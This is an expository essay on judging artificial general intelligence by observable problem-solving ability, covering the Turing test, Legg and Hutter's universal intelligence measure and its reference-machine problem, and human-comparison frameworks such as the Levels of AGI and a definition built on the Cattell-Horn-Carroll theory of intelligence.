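# Observable problem-solving ability as a criterion for artificial general intelligence

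## What does it mean to judge general intelligence by what a system can be seen to do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can handle roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people handle, rather than just one. The term dates from 1997 and spread among researchers in the 2000s. Several AI companies now have AGI as their stated goal, forecasters try to predict when it will arrive, and some researchers use it to mark the point at which extreme risks begin. These uses all require a way to tell whether a particular machine qualifies. The usual proposal is to give the machine problems from many fields, under conditions that outsiders can check, and compare its results with people's. This is called an observable criterion because it judges the machine only by what it does. It leaves out how the machine reaches its answers and whether it has any inner life, and much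 of the argument about it is over whether those omissions matter.

### Four things a definition can refer to

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) suggests questions to put to a machine, including a sum, 34957 plus 70764, and a chess position in which a single rook move gives mate. A pocket calculator could do only the sum, though instantly, and a chess program could solve only the chess problem. A schoolchild who knows how the pieces move could do both, slowly and perhaps with a mistake in the carrying.

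A child's answers to sums, the time they took and the mistakes in them are behaviour. The teacher wants to know whether the child has a capacity, the ability to add, which also covers all the sums that nobody has set yet. A child who copies the answer 105,721 from a neighbour's page behaves, for that one sum, just like a child who can add, and the teacher finds out the difference by setting another sum. Since nobody can see the capacity itself, the teacher infers it from a pattern of answers.

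The mechanism is the internal process that produces the behaviour. The child works column by column, the calculator switches currents in a circuit, and a third device might hold a printed table of sums, but all three could earn the same mark. Inner experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, means that there is something it is like to be the system. The child may be bored by the sum, and few people think the calculator is, but we can't tell either from the answer 105,721.

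Definitions of AGI differ in whether they refer to a system's capabilities or its processes. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine formulations of AGI or something close to it and recommended defining AGI by capabilities. They held that an AGI need not be conscious, or think or understand in a human-like way. The paper groups all of these as "processes", which is convenient but doesn't distinguish mechanism from experience. Engineers can at least try to study a program's mechanism, and the paper allows that such research may one day supply measures of process, but it also notes that scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in machines.

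*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists abilities in terms of what a system is able to accomplish, whatever the means. "Able to" refers to capacity. Morris and colleagues also focus on capacity when they insist on potential over deployment, so that a system that could do the work counts as AGI even if law or caution keeps it from doing any. Strictly, then, both definitions are about capacity. Behaviour is the evidence for that capacity, and the example of the copying child shows that this evidence can mislead.

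### Breadth, depth and the terms of a test

The calculator and the chess program are narrow systems, which can be superb but only at one kind of task. Morris and colleagues classify systems by performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. They classify calculator software as narrow and not AI, and Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, as narrow but performing at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. They classify the chatbots of 2023 as general but only "emerging", meaning about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

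On this definition, a system's breadth depends on the level of performance required. Generality can be measured as the fraction of *N* tasks for which the system's score, *s(t)*, is at least the passing score, *b(t)*. Lowering every *b(t)* can therefore raise a schoolchild's measured generality without the child learning anything. Researchers have disagreed about this performance requirement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGIs because they could discuss, translate, write and code across so many subjects. Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth was crucial but replied that it had to come with a level of performance, so a model that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct should not yet be credited with mathematical ability.

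The claim that a child is a better problem solver than a calculator can be checked only once four things are specified. The first is the set of tasks, since the calculator would do better on a test made up entirely of sums. The second is a comparison group, because a score that is excellent for a nine-year-old may be poor for an accountant. The third is a passing level, which sets the share of that group the candidate must match, such as half or nearly all. The fourth is the testing conditions, including the time allowed, the instructions, the tools and whether the candidate has seen the questions before.

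Test conditions can decide the result. A child with a calculator can do arithmetic as well as the calculator alone. Burnell and colleagues see the same difficulty with AI systems, whose scores depend partly on the harness, the software around a model that passes it inputs, memory and tools. They acknowledge that crediting the model with the whole score is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They still favour testing the whole system, partly because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and its parts may be hard to separate. They also want people to do the same tasks as the AI systems, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools, and they want the questions kept private before the test.

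### From the imitation game to "AGI"

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He argued that answering the question from the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Typing keeps looks and voices from influencing the interrogator, and the questions can cover almost any field of human activity, which makes the test general.

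He also made a forecast. In about fifty years, he thought, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. People often take those figures for the pass mark. Graham Oppy and David Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, point out that they belong to the prediction, and that the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges are all adjustable in the test itself. Turing was a good deal more cautious about the unrestricted version: according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, he said in 1952 that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass it. (Language models have since passed some versions.)

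Turing's imitation game measures how closely a system resembles a person, and it measures problem solving only as far as that resemblance requires. In his sample dialogue, the respondent is asked to add two numbers and answers 105621 after about thirty seconds. The correct total is 105721. A slow, slightly wrong answer helps a machine pass for human, whereas a calculator's instant, correct one would reveal that it is a machine. Later criteria for AGI mostly dropped the requirement to pass for human and scored the answers instead.

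A few years after Turing's paper, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw set out to build a machine with some breadth. On 9 August 1956, their Logic Theorist produced its first proof of a theorem from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. The program was impressive, but all its methods and knowledge were specific to propositional logic, according to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992). Newell and his colleagues did not want to keep writing a separate program for each subject, so in 1957 they created the General Problem Solver (GPS), which separated knowledge of a particular problem from the strategy for solving it. A user described the objects in the problem and the operations allowed on them. GPS then compared the current state with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. If that operation could not yet be applied,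 GPS set a subgoal to remove the obstacle.

Peter Norvig's textbook chapter on GPS describes the aim as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it. GPS could solve formal puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between pegs, but real-world problems had too many possible paths for it to search effectively. Even when GPS succeeded, a person had already supplied the description by turning the problem into objects and operations, which is often the hard part. How much of the generality came from GPS and how much from its users again depends on the testing conditions.

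The program's makers did not mean to judge it by results alone either. Newell wrote in a memorandum for RAND, the research corporation, that the program was meant to explore both the general mechanisms of problem solving and how humans solve problems. A program that solved every puzzle by brute force would have served the second purpose badly. Simon made a much broader claim, announcing that there were now in the world "machines that think, that learn and create". Whether success at puzzles can support that claim is still disputed.

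The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race. Gubrud wrote that a fully automated war machine had always lacked a general replacement for the human brain, and he used the phrase to name that replacement. In the sentence after his definition, he added that such systems need not be "conscious" or have any other competence irrelevant to their use. They had to be able to take over from people in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. Later papers tend to quote the definition without the sentence about consciousness, which is a pity, because it shows that the first account of AGI already set inner experience aside.

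Nobody in the field seems to have noticed Gubrud's paper at the time. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-wrote both of the Google DeepMind frameworks described above, came up with the same phrase independently when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a book title. Burnell and colleagues date this to 2001, but Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers it as "2002 or so". He adds that the working title had been "Real AI" and that "strong AI" was unsuitable, partly because philosophers already used it for a thesis about minds. Goertzel and Pennachin believed this body of work had no name, and wrote in *Artificial general intelligence* (2007) that they would "christen" it. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper some years later.

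The two definitions overlap less than one would expect from their shared name. The table compares them phrase by phrase, using the 2007 wording as Burnell and colleagues quote it.

| Definition | Phrase | What it refers to | Can an outsider observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" | Mechanism, except for speed | Speed, yes; complexity only by looking inside |
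| 1997 | "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" | Capacity | Indirectly, through tests |
| 1997 | "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" | Capacity for work | Yes, by putting the system to work |
| 2007 | "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" | Capacity or experience, depending on the reading | Only if it means a capacity |
| 2007 | "autonomous self-control" | Capacity | Largely, by leaving the system unsupervised |
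| 2007 | "solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" | Capacity | Yes, through tests |
| 2007 | "learn to solve new problems" | Capacity | Yes, if the tester knows what the system started with |

Gubrud's comparison with the brain fits poorly with his own remark that the systems need not be modelled on it, and his argument does not need the comparison. "Self-understanding" is harder to set aside. If it means a felt awareness of oneself, none of the tests under discussion can detect it. But it could also mean knowledge of one's own working. A child who says "I'm not sure about the last column", and who tends to be wrong in just the columns that prompt the remark, shows such knowledge in a way a teacher can check. Burnell and colleagues include something close to this among their ten faculties. They call it metacognition, which covers what a system knows about its own cognitive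 processes and how well it monitors and controls them.

### Is behaviour a sign of intelligence or the thing itself?

If a machine meets a criterion of this sort, one may make either a constitutive or an evidential claim about its intelligence. The constitutive claim is that the machine is intelligent because intelligence consists in solving problems across many fields, with no further fact to discover. The evidential claim is that the machine is probably intelligent, since problem solving is a good sign of intelligence, as fever is of infection. Later discoveries can overturn this second claim. Oppy and Dowe cite the philosopher James Moor's example of a machine that passes a Turing test but is then found to have been operated remotely by a person. Everyone withdraws the verdict that the machine is intelligent, even though the transcript is the same.

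The literature has finer grades than these two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes four readings of Turing's test, on which passing is

- both necessary and sufficient for intelligence, as a matter of logic;
- logically sufficient, though not necessary;
- sufficient unless something else defeats the inference;
- or support that merely makes intelligence more probable.

The objections that matter depend on how strong the claim is. A single coherent description of an unintelligent machine that passes a test refutes the claim that passing logically guarantees intelligence. The machine could be one that nobody could build, such as one that looks up every reply in an unimaginably large table. Such a machine doesn't refute the weaker claim that passing makes intelligence likely. Easy ways of passing without intelligence do threaten that claim if they could occur in practice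 or already have, such as through leaked questions, a lucky run, or an inexpert judge.

Scholars disagree about what Turing thought success in the imitation game would show. He spoke of a "criterion" for thinking, but he granted that a machine might lose because its thinking was so unlike a human's, so losing doesn't prove that a machine can't think. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science concludes that he considered success sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Oppy and Dowe attribute a weaker claim to him, that each success makes intelligence more probable by an amount that depends on the length and number of the games and the skill of the players. This reading makes the test easier to defend, but it fits awkwardly with his remark that the original question, "Can machines think?", was "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. If the question has no meaning, it is hard to see what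 winning the game would be evidence of. Perhaps he meant only that the wording was too vague to work with.

Shieber (2008), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, starts from two attitudes that he considers well founded but contradictory. Philosophers generally regard the test as hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet if a machine passed a full-blown version, refusing to call it intelligent would seem ornery. Much of the conflict disappears if the philosophers are rejecting a constitutive claim, that passing the test is what intelligence consists in, and the willingness to call the machine intelligent rests on an evidential claim, that passing is evidence of intelligence.

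People who define AGI by capabilities can also stipulate what the term means. Morris and colleagues do this when they say that a sufficiently broad and capable system is an AGI whatever goes on inside it. They say that whether a machine can think is "orthogonal" to what it can do. Test scores are still evidence that a system has the required capacity, and having that capacity makes it an AGI by definition. An argument that such a machine understands nothing would not change its status as an AGI, but it would bear on whether the word "intelligence" belongs in the name.

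## Can general ability be defined without comparing machines to people?

Someone who defines AGI by capabilities still has to say how much capability is enough, and the usual yardstick is what people can do. IQ tests have the same feature, since an IQ score only gives a person's position within a population. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, thought a relative score would suit machines badly. Some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and every technical advance would change the population being compared. They wanted an absolute measure that could rank anything from a fly to a superintelligence on a single scale. (Some researchers deny that intelligence has a single scale at all.)

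Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on a collection of expert definitions to describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

### The formula

An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. In each round the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well it is doing. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins only if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a capable player notices this from the results and changes the guess. The framework uses rewards instead of instructions,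 as people do when they train dogs, because not every agent understands language.

The measure adds up the agent's success over all environments and gives simpler ones more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, described only by how likely it is to take each action after each possible history of observations, rewards and actions.
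- μ (mu) is one environment, described by how likely each observation and reward is after each possible history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity.
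- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ (sigma) stands for adding up, and Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The environments in E must be weighted unequally, because E is infinite and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter based their weights on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields those four numbers when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which a tester would mark wrong. If simple environments carry most of the weight, an agent that favors simple explanations will do well on average.

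*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Someone who agrees could keep the sum and choose other weights, but would need to justify them differently.

A complex environment can also be easy. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its program is long, so its weight is small.

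The formula gives plausible rankings for simple agents. Deep Blue scores very low because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment, chess, and badly almost everywhere else. A program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after each observation scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. A version that uses the last two steps scores higher still because it can learn, for instance, that an environment rewards only alternating between two actions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised and no computer could run, ranks highest. It weighs every computable environment that fits its experience so far, giving simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

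Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence makes no reference to people. It draws its tasks from the space of possible programs, rather than from schools or workplaces, and does not use human scores to set a pass mark. They also did not assume that people would do especially well. Because much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from human senses, they wondered whether a person's universal intelligence might be "not that high" compared with that of some learning algorithms.

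The formula leaves out experience because it represents an agent only by how it acts. Two agents that would always act alike get the same score, even if only one has a rich inner life, and the reward is a number that the agent need not enjoy. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional". For their purpose, consciousness matters only if it measurably affects performance, though they don't deny that it exists.

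### What counts as a simple problem?

The formula gives simple environments so much weight that an agent can succeed in more environments and still score lower. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Agent A collects the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, while agent B does the reverse. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, even though B succeeds in twice as many environments.

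On a different reference machine, the same three environments could have complexities of 3, 1 and 2 bits. B would then win easily, even though both agents behave exactly as before.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.5 (1 bit) | 0.125 (3 bits) |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.25 (2 bits) | 0.5 (1 bit) |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.125 (3 bits) | 0.25 (2 bits) |
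| **A's score** | | | **0.5** | **0.125** |
| **B's score** | | | **0.375** | **0.75** |

A reference machine is in effect a programming language, and the same description may be much longer in one language than in another. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) gives the example of a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, which would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly. A machine resembling Prolog, a language for logic, would give more weight to environments with logical rules.

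Mathematicians usually worry little about the choice of machine, because one universal machine can imitate another given a translator program. Switching machines therefore changes any complexity by at most the translator's length, and 100 bits hardly matter for a string of a billion bits. In the universal intelligence formula, though, complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. In the example above, changes of at most two bits were enough to reverse the ranking.

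Legg and Hutter (2007) acknowledged that the choice of reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that with a suitable reference machine, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, including the policy of doing nothing.

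The proof uses a world that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever after the agent's first move. It then constructs a reference machine on which this world has a very short program, so that it outweighs all other worlds combined. On that machine, doing nothing is close to the best available policy, and an agent that explores its surroundings scores very poorly.

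The same method can give a score near 0 to AIXI, the agent that was supposed to be perfect. Once we know which action AIXI takes first, we can give nearly all the weight to a world where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. Other agents can then score almost 1. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter call machines that rank an idle agent above a person unnatural, and nobody would pick one to run a fair test. Their theorem doesn't show that any sensible machine would produce such a ranking, but there is no independent account of "sensible". Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machines by asking how briefly machines can simulate one another, but the mathematics yielded no answer. Another idea is to accept only machines that have a short description on some standard machine, which leaves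 the choice of standard machine open.

Choosing a reference machine therefore amounts to choosing which tasks count and how much. Every test of general ability requires this choice. It is at least visible in a test built from school subjects or jobs, whereas in the universal measure it is hidden in the choice of a programming language.

### From a definition to a test

Even with an agreed machine, nobody could calculate Υ exactly. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes it. A tester who finds a 50-bit program has shown that the complexity is at most 50 bits. To show that it is exactly 50, the tester must rule out every shorter program, and the obvious way is to run them all and check their output. Some will still be running after a year, and no general procedure can tell whether a given program will eventually stop, so the tester cannot in general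 establish the exact complexity. The sum that defines Υ also has infinitely many terms.

Legg and Hutter did not consider it a defect that their definition cannot be computed. They compared it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but defining randomness as passing a fixed set of checks would be worse, because someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Similarly, an AI system can be tuned to pass particular tests without having general ability. Deciding whether an actual machine meets a definition that cannot be computed still requires a workable approximation.

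José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had already published a partial model in 1998, the C-test, which asks people to continue letter sequences such as "a, d, g, j" (the next letter is "m"). They measured difficulty with Leonid Levin's computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Because running time counts, the search for the lowest-scoring program can end without waiting for programs that run forever. Legg and Hutter admired the C-test but objected that the examinee only predicts and never acts, so the test cannot detect skill at exploring or planning.

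*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) presents an interactive successor, the anytime test, intended for any examinee, whether human, animal, machine or extraterrestrial, at any speed and any level of ability. The test adapts to the examinee's level, and the tester can stop it at any time and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test lasts. The paper describes four versions, which differ in whether they have this anytime feature and whether they take speed into account.

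Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also restricted the environments. Each must be balanced, so that random behaviour earns zero on average, and no sequence of actions may leave the examinee stuck where its actions no longer affect its rewards. The second condition excludes the trap worlds in Leike and Hutter's proofs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also departed from the 2007 formula by giving complex environments more weight.

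Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original. They generated programs at random, bit by bit, and used each program as an environment. A particular program of 20 bits comes up with probability 2^(−20), so shorter programs appear more often, and they could weight programs this way without calculating complexities. Their reference machine was BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for randomness. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps of computation in a round, which removed those that never stop. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

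They then tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as they had expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that tracks only the average reward of each action, then three increasingly refined versions of a standard learning algorithm. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI, scored highest. It lost its lead in shorter trials, apparently because its more elaborate model of the world takes longer to learn. Changing the number of symbols available, or the order in which the agent received observations and rewards, did not change the results qualitatively.

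This is some evidence that a simple reference machine need not produce absurd rankings. The evidence is limited because every variation was on BF, which Legg and Veness describe as the only reference machine they tried. The agents were also of a similar type, and the test worked only in that it confirmed a ranking its designers already believed. No person took part, and it is hard to see how one could have, since a single trial of 100,000 rounds at four seconds a move would take more than four and a half days without sleep.

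### People against a simple learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) made the anytime test short enough for people by simplifying it and fixing its length at 350 moves across seven environments. Each environment was a set of three to nine coloured squares linked by permitted moves. Two computer-controlled characters, Good and Evil, moved around the squares in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards behind and Evil left negative ones. The characters' symbols didn't show which was which, so the examinee had to find out, learn the pattern and follow Good.

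Twenty doctoral students and staff from a university department took the test, and so did Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each situation. On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and the algorithm 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = .506).

A comparison with only twenty people does not establish that the two were equal, and the conditions mostly favoured the algorithm. The researchers had first tried 400 combinations of its two main settings, with 1,000 practice sessions for each, and chosen one that performed well. The algorithm also started each environment afresh, whereas people could carry over habits from the last one. The theory was partly right about what makes a task hard, since more complex patterns tended to bring lower rewards. The correlation was −0.26 for the people and −0.44 for the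 algorithm, so complexity accounted for about 7 and 20 per cent of the variation in their rewards respectively.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that their results did not represent the real difference in intelligence between Q-learning and people, and that the test was probably not general enough. They suspected the weighting, because a distribution that favours short programs produces mostly very simple patterns with little room for rich interaction. They proposed giving more weight to environments that call for social abilities or for building on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness, commenting on the experiment, suspected instead that its simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people, and thought the design differed too much from the universal measure.

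Both explanations are plausible, and both treat the result as a fault in the test. Rejecting the result was surely right, since Q-learning cannot hold a conversation or plan a journey. But the reason for rejecting it was a prior belief about how people compare with a simple algorithm, and the universal measure was meant to avoid such comparisons. The alternative, which Legg and Hutter had left open, would be to accept the score and say that people are not very good at general problem solving in the universal sense. That would keep the measure independent of comparisons with people, but it would no longer measure what most people mean by general intelligence.

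### The return to human comparison

The formal approach showed that general ability can be defined exactly without mentioning people or experience. The definition has no ceiling at the human level, so it would still make sense for machines that outperform everyone who writes tests. Because it is precise, Leike and Hutter could prove where it fails. Nobody could do that for a phrase such as "a wide range of tasks", which also depends on a choice of tasks but leaves it unstated.

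However, the formula has no pass mark for deciding whether a particular machine is an AGI. An employer could not tell from a score of 0.4 whether the system could keep a company's accounts, and a government could not tell whether it could run a mine. Comparing machines to people fills this gap. People's jobs and school subjects suggest which tasks to include, and their results on a test of those tasks, which they can take in an afternoon, show what a good score is.

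Legg and Hutter have themselves adopted human comparisons in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote. The report keeps the theory of universal AI as the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence, but defines the nearer points by comparison with people. AGI is at the human level, and superintelligence exceeds large organisations of people. The anytime test now appears mainly in lists of proposed tests. One such list is in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests and concedes that none is generally accepted.

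Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, observes that even François Chollet's ARC puzzles, which grew out of the same branch of mathematics, are mostly made by hand, and their difficulty is based on human performance. Hernández-Orallo's new version of the C-test measures difficulty in bits and needs no human scores. The main change is that the reference machine is now a language model. The "program" for a sequence is a description in ordinary language, scored by how improbable its wording is under the model and how long the model takes to carry it out. For example, the sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" has the short program "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy".

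Twelve models took the test, and their performance fell as complexity rose (rank correlation −0.79). Their scores also agreed fairly well (0.76) with an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The method could still produce verified questions that were too hard for the strongest model, across a range of about 190 bits. A test calibrated on human scores could not easily do this.

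Using a language model as the reference machine deals with the arbitrary choice of machine by "fixing the representations to human culture", as Hernández-Orallo puts it. A minimal computer would have to store every item in the list of Mediterranean countries, but a language model has learned the list from human writing and can retrieve it from a few words. People no longer set the pass mark in this test, but their writing determines which problems count as simple.

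## Which human abilities must a system match, and which humans are the standard?

Anyone who measures machines against people has to choose which abilities to test and which people to use as the standard. The universal measure was meant to avoid both choices, but three schemes published between 2023 and 2026 make them explicitly. Their lists of abilities overlap a good deal, but they use quite different people as the standard, and the same system can pass or fail depending on which people it is compared with.

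### Levels of skill, task by task

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that recommended defining AGI by capabilities, classifies systems by performance and generality in a grid. The rows are levels of performance, and the two columns separate narrow systems from general ones, which must do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

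| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | The voice assistant Siri | None in 2023 |
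| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None in 2023 |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None in 2023 |

Other definitions of AGI correspond to different levels on Morris and colleagues' scale. They think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most earlier writers meant. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that chatbots were already AGIs at level 1, and OpenAI's standard, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, at level 4. Some of the disagreement over whether AGI exists is therefore about which level should be called AGI.

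The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so the comparison group changes with the task. For English writing, the group is adults who are literate and fluent in English, since writing better than someone who never learned the language proves very little. Morris and colleagues don't always follow this rule. They rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. Under the rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw. A picture better than nine in ten adults could draw may still be worse than the median illustrator's.

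A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at some tasks and poor at a few. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding, but not at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right, so they rated them only Emerging overall.

Three of the framework's six principles are already familiar: capabilities over processes, generality together with performance, and potential over deployment. The fourth limits the tasks to cognitive and metacognitive ones. Morris and colleagues consider metacognition essential because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use, so it must be able to learn new skills and ask for help when needed. The fifth is ecological validity, which means testing things that people value in real life, even if a computer can't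 mark the answers. The last is to describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

However, the framework is not yet a test, because it has no list of tasks and no rule for how many a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but short of 100%, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Showing that a system falls short is fairly easy, since a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. A favourable verdict could always be challenged with a new task. Morris and colleagues would accept one once the remaining failures are too specialised to matter in practice, which is sensible but relies heavily on the tester's judgement.

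### A list from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a "well-educated adult" in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It lists ten abilities, drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory grew out of more than a century of mental testing. Researchers gave people many different tests and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The resulting hierarchy has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow the theory at least loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human cognition,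 though they refer readers to its critics.

Each broad ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. The table lists each ability with an example task and the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6% | 10% |
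| Mathematics | Work out the chance that a flight is overbooked | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a grid of shapes | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Say whether two short tunes are the same | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a face first seen two days ago | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List words that rhyme with "tone" in a minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
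| Auditory processing | Judge by ear whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Close a row of browser tabs one by one | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The equal weights reflect ignorance about machines. Among people, those who do well on reasoning puzzles tend to do well on other tests too, so a psychologist might give such puzzles extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the same pattern may not hold for AI systems. They also recommend publishing all ten scores, because the total can hide a crippling weakness. (Whether the ten should be added up at all is a separate question.)

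GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it couldn't process images or sound, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 still scored zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements made confidently. One sample question asks which strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never fought one.

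### What the zero for memory means

Most of the tests of long-term storage are not very demanding for a person. In one, a tester introduces the system to several faces and names, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, then opens a new session and asks who is who. Others ask the system to recall the main events of a 3,000-word story, a limerick word for word, or a set of 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy. In another, the user mentions weighing 160 pounds and no longer 155. After a week's worth of experiences, the user asks for a body mass index, and the system should use the new weight without a reminder. Both models scored zero in every category of long-term storage.

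GPT-5 could use what a user had told it earlier in the same conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues count a model's context window, the text it can take in at once, as working memory. Developers often put whole codebases or long histories there to make up for the lack of long-term storage. The paper calls this a "capability contortion", the use of a strength in one area to compensate for a weakness in another, and argues that it becomes expensive and eventually fails on work that lasts days or weeks.

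The score of zero depends partly on the testing conditions, which require a new session with external tools, such as internet search, switched off. The rules don't specify whether notes the harness saves between sessions count as an external tool. The paper's remarks about search suggest that such notes would be another workaround, since the paper calls for new experience to become part of the system, perhaps through a module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings.

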